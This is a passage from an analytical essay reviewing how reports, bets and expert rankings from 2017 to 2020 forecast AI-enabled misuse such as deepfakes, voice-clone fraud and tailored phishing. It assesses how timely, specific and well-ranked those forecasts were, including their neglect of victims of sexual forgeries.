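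He also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop covert MADCOMs as a deterrent. Like Stein's faked surrender, this was an offensive use of the technology, but Chessen set tighter limits. He thought damaging facts would normally be enough, and that in peacetime the agencies should use disinformation only in extreme circumstances. He worried that an unscrupulous future administration might use such a system against its own public.

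Most of the proposals to government concern foreign actors, even though American parties and companies use the same tools in his first scenario. He mentions fraud only in passing, saying that machines impersonating people would open new routes for espionage and theft.

### The Oxford workshop

The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", and had no government client. Three university research centres in Oxford and Cambridge held the workshop on 19 and 20 February 2017. Its 36 listed participants agreed not to reveal outside the room who had said what. On the first day they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed scenarios and later defences in groups. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had chaired the workshop, drafted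 the report with others and sent it to the participants and outside experts for comment. The 26 authors acknowledge that they still disagree on many points.

They limited the report to deliberate misuse. They expected that over five years AI would expand familiar attacks, introduce new ones, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

The report's clearest account of how AI could expand existing threats concerns spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than mass spam but takes skilled labour. If a successful fraud yields 2,000 dollars, a criminal who spends 20 dollars' worth of time on each message breaks even when one in 100 succeeds. If software can write an equally personal message for one cent, one success in 200,000 is enough, and the criminal can profitably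 attack people who were not worth the effort before. The argument holds for any software that writes passable messages cheaply, even if a skilled human writes better ones, which is probably why it has lasted better than most of the stories around it.

One of those stories features Jackie, who manages a company's cleaning robot and likes model trains. Software studies her online profile and recommends an advertisement for a train sale. A hired freelancer then prepares an infected brochure. When Jackie opens it and logs in to the robot, the attackers get her password. In other digital scenarios, software negotiates with ransomware victims or chooses targets by estimating their wealth and willingness to pay.

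The warning about voices concerned a more immediate threat. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech should not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, unless the recordings had authentication built in. They gave Lyrebird's planned voice-copying service as their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, because criminals could use it for automated spear phishing. The fraud using a chief executive's cloned voice took place about a year later, in 2019.

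For politics, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalized disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts, and floods of false or distracting material that bury real information. But the only full story in its political section is about surveillance. A prediction system flags a man who rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest, and police pick him up.

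*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also anticipated the liar's dividend, though not by that name, warning that good fakes might "make it easier for people to deny allegations against them". American defendants had already tried this excuse with photographs, but the paper predicted that it would spread to video in general, including footage of war crimes in Syria. According to the paper, recording and authentication technology still had an edge over forgery in early 2018. It gave no date for when that edge might disappear.

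There are four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and contact those affected when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practice from older fields with similar problems, such as computer security.
4. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

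Few people would disagree with these recommendations, but they are hard to act on. The authors explained that they wanted to draw attention to ideas worth investigating and feared that detailed proposals might not work. The ideas for further research are more concrete. In one, researchers would assess the risks of a sensitive result before publishing it. In another, called central access licensing, a company keeps its system on its own computers and lets customers use it under conditions. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, which released a language model in stages the following year.

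They were much warier of export controls than Chessen, who suggested looking at the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states regulate exports of goods with civilian and military uses. They argued, in effect, that governments had already tried this with cryptography and had run into difficulties. Like encryption software, AI is a set of methods that runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses, so controls on it might well fail in the same way.

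Brundage and colleagues also cautioned that some scenarios might not be technically possible in five years, and that people would certainly invent malicious uses the report had missed. This was fair warning, but readers still judge the relative importance of threats by what a report includes. The scenario chapter lists 19 kinds of attack, of which five involve drones, robots or other physical weapons and two clearly involve a forged face or voice. In the analysis that follows, physical attacks get about as many pages as political ones. Like Allen and Chan, Brundage and colleagues were reacting to real events, since Islamic State had already attacked with cheap drones. They expected AI to let lone attackers do the same with little skill, but this has happened much less than fraud by impersonation.

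### The three reports side by side

The table applies the five questions to each report as a whole, using its most specific warnings about synthetic media. The lead times end at well-known cases, so they measure how early a warning came but not how accurate the rest of the report was.

| Question | Allen and Chan, July 2017 | Chessen, September 2017 | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
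| Harm | Yes: an impostor on a video call; a market panic over false news | Partly: faked videos of leaders, but mostly a general loss of agreed facts | Yes: a false contact wins trust; a forged leader makes inflammatory remarks |
| Mechanism | Partly: forged media combined with a hacked account and bots | Yes: profile the person, tailor the message, test it, repeat | Yes for phishing; little detail on political video |
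| Perpetrators and victims | Partly: amateurs as well as states could forge; the victims are mainly institutions | Partly: states, parties and extremists target the public and journalists | Partly: anyone with visible contacts is a target; attackers are vague |
| Lead time | Almost six years to the Pentagon picture; six and a half to Arup | Four and a half years to the fake Zelensky surrender; about five to ChatGPT | About a year to the cloned-voice fraud; almost six to Arup |
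| Ranking | No | Only of two dangers, neither of them a type of attack | No order among scenarios, though manipulation of people seemed hardest to stop |

The two dangers Chessen ranked were that the public might accept that truth no longer exists and that democracies might fight back with their own disinformation. He may be right about both, but his ranking doesn't help an official choose between protecting elections and protecting bank customers.

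Brundage and colleagues came closer to useful advice on priorities in their closing analysis. They expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers. They also expected large companies and governments to get good defences first, leaving small businesses, individuals and poorer states exposed unless someone built protection into ordinary products or offered it cheaply. A regulator could have used this analysis in 2018, but it comes some thirty pages after the scenarios and is not among the main recommendations.

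### Sexual images and the people in them

All three reports mention sexual forgery, but each treats it as a problem for someone other than the person depicted. Allen and Chan list a celebrity's sex tape alongside a politician taking a bribe and a soldier committing a war crime. They use these examples to argue that viewers will soon be unable to assume that what they see on video happened, a point Allen also made in Wired. Chessen describes leaders shown in falsified, compromising situations, but is concerned with the collapse of their governments.

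Brundage and colleagues had real deepfake videos to discuss. They described the face-swapped "adult videos" on Reddit as an early sign that seeing would no longer be believing, and noted that the forums clearly labelled them as fictitious. They did not mention that the women in the videos had not consented. They wrote that Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread of the face-swapping tool by cracking down on it, but offered no measurements to support this.

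A video labeled as fake can still humiliate the woman whose face it shows. This harm does not depend on deceiving anyone, so better detection will not remove it. The labels should have made this clear, but all three reports treated forgery as a problem of false belief. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already concluded in 1996 that forged images of children could do harm without deceiving anyone.

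Chessen has a reasonable excuse because he was writing about propaganda, as do Allen and Chan, who were advising an intelligence agency. The excuse is weaker for Brundage and colleagues, who included individuals in their scope by defining malicious use as anything intended to compromise the security of "individuals, groups, or a society".

The choice of participants may be part of the explanation. Most people at the workshop came from AI laboratories, universities and research institutes on security and global risks, with one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. None represented a police force, a bank, a telephone company or a group that supports victims of abuse. The report recommended involving more kinds of people, including national security experts, ethicists, businesses and the general public, but its suggestions did not include the police or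 victims.

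## 2018 to early 2019: warnings and bets after the first deepfakes

The Reddit videos showed that people without special training could put one person's face on another's body. Writers on deepfakes in 2018 could therefore start from a real case and ask what people would do with the tool next. Most soon turned from pornography to politics.

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, law professors at the universities of Texas and Maryland, wrote the fullest of these arguments. In *Deepfakes*, a post of 21 February on the legal website Lawfare, Chesney and Citron (2018) called the sex videos "just the tip of the iceberg". But they also asked what a forged video does to the person in it, and Citron had spent years writing about the online harassment of women.

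### Chesney and Citron's argument

In July, Chesney and Citron (2018) posted a 68-page draft of *Deep Fakes*, which the California Law Review later published in revised form. *Deep Fakes* began with how the tools would spread. A dangerous technology stays in few hands if it needs something scarce, as a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A deepfake mostly needs knowledge, which researchers publish, so Chesney and Citron thought the tools were sure to spread whatever anyone did to stop them. A New York Times reporter had already used a program called FakeApp, with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, to make a semi-realistic video of his own face on Pratt's body.

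Chesney and Citron then explained why forgeries would spread. People pass on what others seem to have checked, they like to share bad news and surprises, and social networks mostly show them posts they agree with. They cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Bots spread both kinds equally, so people were responsible for the difference.

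Even with cheap tools and a credulous audience, a propagandist might choose an ordinary lie or a clumsy edit over a deepfake. Chesney and Citron addressed this by asserting that what held political forgers back had "much more to do with means than motive". As the tools improved, they thought, well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Nobody can prove that prediction wrong, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline. The claim about means and motive is easier to disprove, and the next two American elections tested it.

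They divide harms to individuals into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation covers blackmail with a fake that the victim can't disprove in time, and sham kidnappings in which the family hears the supposed hostage's voice. It also covers sexual videos, and the authors expected most of the victims to be female. They cite a user of the chat service Discord who said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Sabotage means damaging a rival, for instance with a compromising video of a young athlete that appears just as professional teams start choosing players.

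*Deep Fakes* lists eight harms to society: distorted public debate, manipulated elections, distrust of institutions, deeper social divisions, public panic, damaged diplomacy, harm to military and intelligence operations, and journalists' reluctance to report real events for fear of a hoax.

Several of these depend on what Chesney and Citron call a decisional chokepoint, a short period in which people make a choice they can't take back. The start of the draft is one, and so is the eve of an election. This idea is more useful to defenders than the list, because an electoral commission can use it to decide on which days to have staff ready. They illustrated it with the French election of 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them too early, so the campaign had time to expose the trick. They asked what would have happened if a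 forged recording had been released just as the polls opened. In the closest later match, a forged recording of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig the vote circulated two days before the election of September 2023.

The paper covers perpetrators and victims better than the three earlier reports because it includes schoolmates, former boyfriends and business rivals as well as foreign spies. It doesn't rank the harms, though, and it gives much more space to harms to society than to harms to individuals. The introduction to the social harms alone contains eleven short scenarios, so it would be surprising if none had resembled a real event.

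### The liar's dividend

The most lasting idea in Chesney and Citron's paper is that convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Brundage and colleagues had already written that good fakes would help people deny allegations, but Chesney and Citron worked out the mechanism and named it the liar's dividend.

Someone caught on video can make a fake that contradicts the evidence, but somebody may expose it. It is easier to call the real video a deepfake. That excuse is plausible only to people who know that convincing fakes exist, so the "liar's dividend", as Chesney and Citron called the benefit, grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". It does not require many deepfakes, since people need only believe that one is possible.

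In *Disinformation on Steroids*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chesney and Citron wrote that an awareness campaign would "only pour fuel on that fire", which is a difficulty for anyone who issues warnings about deepfakes, including them. In the next sentence they recommended telling the public about deepfakes anyway, but they offered no way to judge how much warning is too much.

They did not fully trust any remedy. Detection lagged behind forgery, and the forensics specialist Hany Farid thought that tools able to establish conclusively whether a video was real were decades away. A general ban would cover satire and routine editing, and would probably fail in court, because the US Supreme Court had held in 2012 that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. They preferred narrower laws against particular harms. They also suggested that websites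 should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they made reasonable efforts to find and remove harmful fakes. They feared that public figures would start recording their whole lives as an alibi, which would reduce everyone's privacy. No market for such recording is known to have developed.

A case that seemed to fit the theory came within six months. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when a video of him appeared, and in January 2019 soldiers attempted a coup. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021), the military believed the video was fake, and Bongo later confirmed it was real. The case fits the theory only loosely, because the doubt hurt the man in the video and didn't help a liar escape blame. In their broadcast, the soldiers also mentioned doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, which a genuine but halting speech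 could have raised just as well.

Better evidence supports the claim that people doubt real footage when it suits them. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

### Three other warnings from the summer of 2018

In June 2018, a month before Chesney and Citron posted their draft, the human-rights organisation WITNESS held a workshop on deepfakes with First Draft, which helps journalists deal with manipulated media. WITNESS helps people film abuses on their phones, and Sam Gregory, a documentary film-maker there, told Knowable Magazine that this work was no longer possible without thinking about the technology's downsides. The dangers WITNESS identified from the meeting included perpetrators dismissing incriminating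 footage as a deepfake, and small edits that make a video useless as evidence by adding or removing a person. Participants had to defend genuine footage for a living, which probably explains why they saw the problem of denial so early.

*Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the summer's most checkable prediction. It said that forged audio and video still seemed wrong even to untrained people but were "likely less than five years away" from fooling them, which set a deadline of July 2023. Gregory Allen, one of the report's authors, had worked on both the Harvard and Oxford reports, so it isn't an independent opinion.

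The forecast came true early. Meneses cites an online quiz, reported in 2020, in which 49 per cent of visitors took Richard Nixon's synthetically altered face for real and 65 per cent took the voice for real. The visitors were not a random sample, but they had some reason to be suspicious. The forecast's weakness is that it set no earliest date, so a good enough fake the following week would also have made it correct. The CNAS paper also forecast that phishing would move from email to telephone and video calls. The cloned-voice fraud followed within a year, and the Arup fraud after five and a half years.

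In August the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network launched the Ethical OS, a toolkit for people who build technology. According to Omidyar Network, it contains 14 scenarios, a checklist of eight risk zones and seven strategies for preparing companies for the future. Nearly 20 companies, schools and start-ups, including the browser maker Mozilla, were already trying it out. Mondaq (2018) lists truth, disinformation and propaganda first among the risk zones. *Risk zone 1*, a training course on that zone, describes a scenario in which algorithms fake video so well that nobody can tell it from real footage.

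That scenario was meant to get developers to ask, before a release, how somebody might abuse the product. A start-up selling cloned voices could have used it. A bank or an electoral commission would have learned nothing practical from it, because it has no attacker, no date and no particular victim.

### The intelligence assessment and the National Academies workshop

On 29 January 2019 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, presented the annual *Worldwide Threat Assessment* to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Its one sentence on deepfakes stated that adversaries and strategic competitors "probably will attempt to use deep fakes or similar machine-learning technologies" to create "convincing—but false—image, audio, and video files" to "augment influence campaigns directed against the United States and our allies and partners".

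The intelligence agencies' standards define "probably" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, so the assessment is closer to a forecast than most official warnings are. However, it gives no date, and the words "attempt" and "similar" make it easy to fulfil. In September 2020 Facebook and the research company Graphika exposed Peace Data, a sham news site run by people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose invented editors had computer-generated faces. Read literally, the assessment had come true in under two years, although most senators had probably imagined a forged speech.

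The committee had also sent questions to the National Security Agency. The National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019) records how Vinh Nguyen, an agency official, described them at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity that spring. The committee asked what threat deepfakes posed, what could reduce it and what the intelligence agencies were doing. Concern about the 2020 presidential election prompted the request, and Nguyen's team had little time to answer. He said the government's position was to expose the people who made deepfakes and to avoid saying publicly whether a recording was fake.

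Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research told the workshop about a case that had already happened in Australia. Somebody had taken a private citizen's photographs from Facebook, made lewd deepfakes from them and spread these along with her personal details. She had no real legal recourse. People harassed her online and in person, and this got worse when some websites removed the material at her request. Stokes also warned about forged audio of chief executives, and thought that political use was only a matter of time.

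Delip Rao of the AI Foundation, which was developing detection tools, spoke partly about the technology's limits. GPT-2 had just appeared. Rao accepted that its sentences followed on from one another, but said that topical coherence, where a text keeps to its subject and makes sense as a whole, was still largely out of reach. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Rao concluded that more data and computing power alone would not be enough, since a model of that scale had not achieved topical coherence.

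That judgement lasted about a year. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters and far more training text. In OpenAI's tests, people asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Rao had allowed that the picture could change as the technology advanced, but he mistakenly treated the largest model of 2019 as a sign of its limits.

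He also argued from cost. His team had automatically altered existing human-written articles for about $100, while training a model like GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000. That was a fair reason to worry about cheap methods in 2019. But a developer pays for training only once, so Chessen's argument about nearly free copies still applied.

The two speakers were closer on whom to protect. In the discussion, Rao said that a fake of a politician would attract scrutiny and that private people would be harder to protect from targeted fakes. But the senators' request was mainly about a presidential election.

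### Bets and dated forecasts

In June 2018 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported a wager among researchers who study AI and its effects on society. According to a repost of the article, *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the "yes" camp bet that by the end of the year somebody would make a deepfake about a political candidate that drew more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The stakes were cocktails. ISPR's *Presence and deepfake video* reports that even the "no" camp said such a scandal would happen eventually.

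No known video met the terms. After the midterms, InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that deepfakes had an impact. The forecasting website Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities and later scores them, had a similar question with the same threshold, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*. Its 81 forecasters gave a combined probability of 20 per cent, and the site resolved the question as No, which gives a good Brier score of 0.04.

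The exact terms mattered because political deepfakes already existed. In April 2018 BuzzFeed released a widely watched video in which a forged Barack Obama warned about deepfakes. A month later a Belgian party circulated a video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, according to *How Relevant is the Turing Test* (2019). Neither man was a candidate in 2018, but someone who had warned only that politicians would appear in deepfakes could have claimed both videos as successful predictions.

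The loser of a definite bet also has to look for the step that went wrong. For the "yes" side to win, somebody had to want to make such a video, make it well enough, reach 2 million viewers and stay ahead of the fact-checkers, all in about six months. If each step had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, which is easy to miss when a vivid story about a forged candidate makes them feel like one event.

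A hypothetical example shows how much an observer could learn from the bet. Suppose that in June 2018 the observer thinks two views equally likely. On the first, political deepfakes are about to become common, and the "yes" camp has a 60 per cent chance of winning. On the second, propagandists will stay with simpler tricks, and the chance is 5 per cent. The "yes" camp's chance of losing is therefore 40 per cent on the first view and 95 per cent on the second. If it loses, the observer's confidence in the first view should fall from 50 per cent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30 per cent. By contrast, a quiet year should barely change anyone's confidence in the statement that a well-timed deepfake could tip an election, because such a year is about as likely whether the statement is true or false.

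Dating a prediction doesn't make it much easier to test if the wording is loose. In late 2018 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, announced that a malicious deepfake of a politician or celebrity would spark a geopolitical incident in 2019. That prediction could be proved wrong. But in the essay behind the announcement, Nesta's data scientist Katja Bego predicted a fake video that "could cause substantial damage to diplomatic relations", and almost any realistic forgery of a head of state could do that.

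When Nesta reviewed its predictions a year later, it used the stricter wording and conceded that no deepfake had triggered an international crisis. It noted that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornographic and that the greater risk at that point was to women, and it mentioned the theft by cloned voice. Bego's essay had mentioned revenge pornography and cybercriminals but judged the risks "on the global stage" to be even higher. So Nesta had known about the harms that did occur but had wrongly ranked them below the global risks.

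Fact-checkers writing for Poynter, an American journalism institute, had predicted that the deepfake threat would stay mostly theoretical in 2019, and afterwards judged that they had been right. It was a good forecast about news. The year's best-known misleading political video was real footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. But the threat was not theoretical for women like the Australian in Stokes's talk. A bet that hundreds of private women would appear in sexual deepfakes by the end of 2019 would very probably have won, but nobody is known to have offered one.

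Meneses collected warnings about deepfakes in the 2020 presidential election from senators, academics and security companies, and found one firm, Nisos, that had forecast in 2019 that deepfakes would not be widespread in disinformation campaigns in that election cycle. Nisos was right. A month before the vote, MPR News (2020) reported that there had been few deepfakes, with one notable exception, a manipulated video of Joe Biden sticking his tongue out, which Trump had tweeted.

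Meneses argues that the warnings helped to prevent malicious political deepfakes by prompting new laws, stricter rules on social networks and a more alert public. That may partly explain 2020, but it can't explain 2018, because the first state laws on election deepfakes date from 2019 and Facebook and Twitter announced their rules in early 2020. Tim Hwang's explanation fits both years. In a 2020 forecast for NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, he argued that the need to avoid being traced, the time needed to train a model and the shortage of suitable data would all limit the use of tailored deepfakes. Ordinary editing and plain lies had none of those drawbacks. On this evidence, Chesney and Citron gave too little weight to motive, at least while deepfakes took more trouble than the alternatives.

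That condition had weakened by the time ChatGPT appeared. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) opened that December, and 211 forecasters put a 75 per cent chance on a damaging deepfake reaching the front page of a major news source in 2023. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes. It was easier to satisfy than the 2018 question because the deepfake didn't have to involve a candidate or reach a minimum audience, so the rise from 20 to 75 per cent overstates how far opinion had moved.

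## 2019 to 2022: expert rankings and sector threat assessments

A bet on a single deepfake by a set date clearly answers a narrow question, but police forces and ministries have to decide which of dozens of possible crimes to focus on. From 2019, several groups tried to help them, either by ranking threats against one another or by studying one sector closely.

### Thirty-one people and a sorting grid

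In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and crime. Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and colleagues published the results in August 2020 as *AI-enabled future crime*, which is probably the most systematic ranking from these years.

The organisers had gathered examples beforehand from research papers, the news and fiction, which they treated as a sign of what people were anxious about. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics, seven came from the private sector and ten came from public bodies such as the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. This was a better mix than at the Oxford workshop two years earlier, which had no police, but the breakdown still has no category for charities or victims' groups. Delegates looked up to 15 years ahead. They could count an act as a crime even if it was still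 legal, because the organisers assumed the law could adapt.

Mixed groups of four to six people wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares. The grid had seven columns, which held one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes. Only one note fits at either end, so a group has to decide which crime is the very worst, but it need not spend time on the exact order of the middling ones. Each group filled a separate grid for each of four dimensions:

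- Harm: the damage to victims or society, including terror.
- Profit: how far the criminal achieves the aim, whether that is money, fear or somebody's ruined reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology, the data and the practical work it needs.
- Defeatability: how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means hard to stop.

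Groups rated each dimension by itself, so they judged harm as if the crime had already succeeded.

Afterwards the organisers numbered the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, averaged the groups' rankings, and rescaled each dimension so that its mean was 0 and its standard deviation 1. They then combined the four numbers for each crime:

threat score = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

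The first sum represents the chance that criminals could carry out the crime, and the second its effect. Because the score is the smaller of the two, a devastating crime that nobody can commit ranks low, and so does an easy crime that achieves little. Risk assessors more often multiply likelihood by severity, but here that would give a crime with −2 on both sums a score of +4, the same as a crime with +2 on both. The organisers then grouped the crimes into eight levels to avoid false precision.

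Audio and video impersonation came top. The table shows all six crimes in the "high" band. The other five are in no strict order.

| Crime | Rated high for | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | All four dimensions | Profit, though still high |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Achievability, harm | Easy to stop with barriers and traffic restrictions |
| Tailored phishing | Profit, achievability, hard to stop | Harm only slightly above average |
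| Disrupting systems that AI controls | Harm, profit, hard to stop | Attackers need detailed knowledge of the system |
| Large-scale blackmail | Profit, hard to stop | Average harm; needs a lot of data and several AI methods |
| AI-written fake news | Harm, achievability, hard to stop | Little money in it |

The delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's son or daughter on a video call to an elderly parent, imitating a voice on the telephone to get into a secure system, or forging a video of a public figure behaving badly. These examples identify the harm, the mechanism and the victims. The exercise also ranked the threat, which none of the reports from 2017 and 2018 had properly done.

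The ranking does worse on lead time. The first well-documented theft by cloned voice, from a British energy firm, was in March 2019, according to *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a joint report by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency, Europol. That was a month after the workshop and 17 months before the ranking appeared. The victim was also a company, whereas Caldwell and colleagues thought that impersonators after money would find individuals easier to rob than institutions.

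Caldwell and colleagues suggested that the most promising targets for intervention were crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to stop, so a high rank did not make a crime the best place to spend money. Impersonation ranked first partly because it is hard to stop. By the paper's test, an official might have started with driverless vehicle attacks, since bollards work against any vehicle. No well-known attack of that kind has happened so far, although the 15-year window runs until 2034.

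The exercise was also small, with too few groups for the organisers to analyse their disagreements in detail. Its write-up is inconsistent. The abstract gives 18 categories of crime, but the text describes 20 (six high, eight medium and six low). The text mentions six groups of delegates, but the caption of the ranking chart mentions five. Neither discrepancy is likely to have changed which crime ranked first. The scores are also relative, so they show that delegates thought impersonation worse than burglary by small robots, but not how likely either is.

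A news story about a new text generator, evidently GPT-2, broke during the workshop and strengthened the delegates' view that AI-written fake news was achievable. The organisers conceded that current worries about elections and disinformation had shaped the ranking, and that some of these worries might prove temporary.

### Harm to one person at a time

AI-assisted stalking ranked in the "low" band, with art forgery and fake product reviews. Delegates rated its harm low because such crimes are "inherently focused on single individuals, with no meaningful scope for operating at scale". For the same reason, they rated the harm of blackmail only average. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledged that delegates typically put severe harm to one person below harm to large numbers, even when the wider harm was slighter or vaguer.

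Sexual deepfakes have no category of their own, although the Reddit videos had appeared more than a year earlier. The nearest entries are impersonation, blackmail and stalking, which also covers domestic abuse, but none of their descriptions mentions forged sexual images of a real person.

Suppose a group at the workshop had added a note saying "sexual deepfake of a private person" and, reasoning as it did about stalking, had scored it 1.5 for achievability, 1.0 for defeatability, −1.0 for harm and −0.5 for profit. These numbers are invented to show how the scoring rule works. Achievability and defeatability sum to 2.5, and harm and profit sum to −1.5, so the threat score would have been −1.5, well down the list.

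Now suppose that the group judges harm by how badly each victim suffers and how many victims there could be, and rates it 1.0. It also applies the workshop's own definition of profit, under which a man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend profits when he succeeds, and rates that 0.5. The second sum and the crime's total score both become 1.5. The total has risen by three points, although the software, the law and the police have not changed. Changing harm alone would have given a total of 0.5, so the narrow reading of profit matters too.

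Another problem with the rule is that better software would not have changed the score in the first version, where the second sum sets it. If a free app had raised achievability from 1.5 to 3.0, the first sum would have risen from 2.5 to 4.0, but the score would have stayed at −1.5. If a group considered harm to one person minor, its score for this crime would not have risen, however easy the crime became.

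The belief that such harm cannot be scaled was already out of date for images. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman (2020) pointed out that new methods needed only one photograph of the victim. One person could therefore use software to collect pictures from social media and make synthetic pornography of thousands of people.

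Other assessments from the period paid more attention to these victims. In September 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government, published a short paper called *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation*. It distinguished present harm from possible harm more clearly than the American reports of 2017 and 2018 had. The Centre had yet to see a convincing deepfake of a politician that could distort public debate, and thought good forgeries were still difficult to make. But it reported that crude ones were already hurting people. It described the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose face appeared in a pornographic forgery shared more than 40,000 times, and the women whom users of the DeepNude app had "undressed". Most viewers of such videos probably knew they were fake, but the Centre recognised that this did not lessen the victims' distress.

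The Centre's remedies were better suited to preventing deception than to helping the victims of sexual forgeries. It said legislation would not be enough and called for investment in screening technology and public education about doctored footage. Screening can help a website find and remove a sexual forgery, but public education does little for the woman depicted. The Centre did support updating the law on sexual images, which the government had just put under review.

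The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, likewise reported in a February 2020 briefing that deepfakes could influence elections but had so far been used mainly for non-consensual pornography.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) aimed to address individual and social harm together. The European Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology requested the study while legislators were working on the EU's AI Act. The researchers reviewed scientific papers, other reports and existing policy, interviewed nine experts, and had experts check the policy options. They looked five years ahead.

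The study sorted the risks of deepfakes into psychological, financial and societal harm, and described how one kind can lead to another. A deepfake usually targets a person first. It may then damage a group or organisation, and many cases together may damage society. The study traced this through a pornographic video, a doctored sound clip offered as evidence, and a false political statement. A forged video of a journalist, for example, might drive her out of public life. Her newspaper would then lose a reporter, and other women might decide to keep quiet. On this view, severe harm to one person can cause harm to society, so the UCL delegates did not have to choose between the two. The study also observed that pornographic deepfakes seemed to target women almost exclusively.

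It did not rank the harms, however, and it concluded overall that people would have to treat all recordings with more suspicion.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol gave the most specific warning about children. Offenders could forge sexual images of a child and use them to coerce the child or demand money. They could also use a false face to win a child's confidence, or make an adult in a sexual image look like a minor. The warning appeared about two years before image generators reached the public. But it was the fourth of seven scenarios in an unranked list, which also included criminals secretly using deepfake hobbyists' powerful computers to mine cryptocurrency.

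### Whether criminals would bother

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol reported that most deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, and asked why there was so little evidence of criminals using the technology. That question did not account for the women in the videos, but it was a good one to ask about fraud.

They also looked for evidence, whereas most earlier reports had relied on imagination. They held a workshop in March 2020 with police, industry advisers and the International Criminal Court, and searched a large collection of suspicious files for malware that contained common machine-learning software, but found none. They also found no malware that connected to commercial AI services. They did find relevant advertisements on criminal forums. One offered a tool that could clone a voice from five seconds of recording. Others offered bots that imitated human listeners on Spotify to earn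 royalties, and a program, rented for about 54 dollars a week, that solved the picture puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

These findings show that criminals were experimenting with the technology but did not yet rely on it. The report suggested three reasons for the slow start: people usually expose fakes quickly, making a convincing video takes skill, and older methods were cheaper and easier. It predicted that making a convincing video would take less skill as tools improved.

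Bateman based his study on the comparison with older methods. In February 2020 Carnegie brought together more than 30 people from finance, technology companies and regulators. Some ranked deepfakes among the industry's most serious technology problems, while others thought them overhyped. Bateman drew on the discussion without claiming a consensus, and wrote ten scenarios using only technology that was already widely available. In each, he took an existing crime, added synthetic media, and considered whether the criminal would gain anything.

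The scenarios can be compared with the fraud criminals were already committing without AI, a baseline that Chessen and the Oxford group lacked. In 2019, for instance, Americans reported losing $667 million to impostor scams, and US businesses reported losing more than $1.7 billion to criminals who tricked staff into making payments, usually through fake or hacked email accounts.

Bateman therefore expected deepfakes to appeal mainly to criminals who research a particular victim. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fraudster who improvises can make 50 calls a day, one in 200 succeeds, and each success brings in 2,000 dollars, for an average of 500 dollars a day. If researching a family and cloning a voice leaves time for only two calls a day, one call in eight has to succeed to earn as much. If the target is a company that might send 243,000 dollars, the amount stolen in the 2019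 fraud, one success in about 1,000 calls is enough. Once preparation becomes quick, the argument Brundage and colleagues made about phishing messages that take little work to produce applies to calls too.

His ten scenarios run from individual victims to central banks:

| Target | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Identity theft; impostor scams; extortion |
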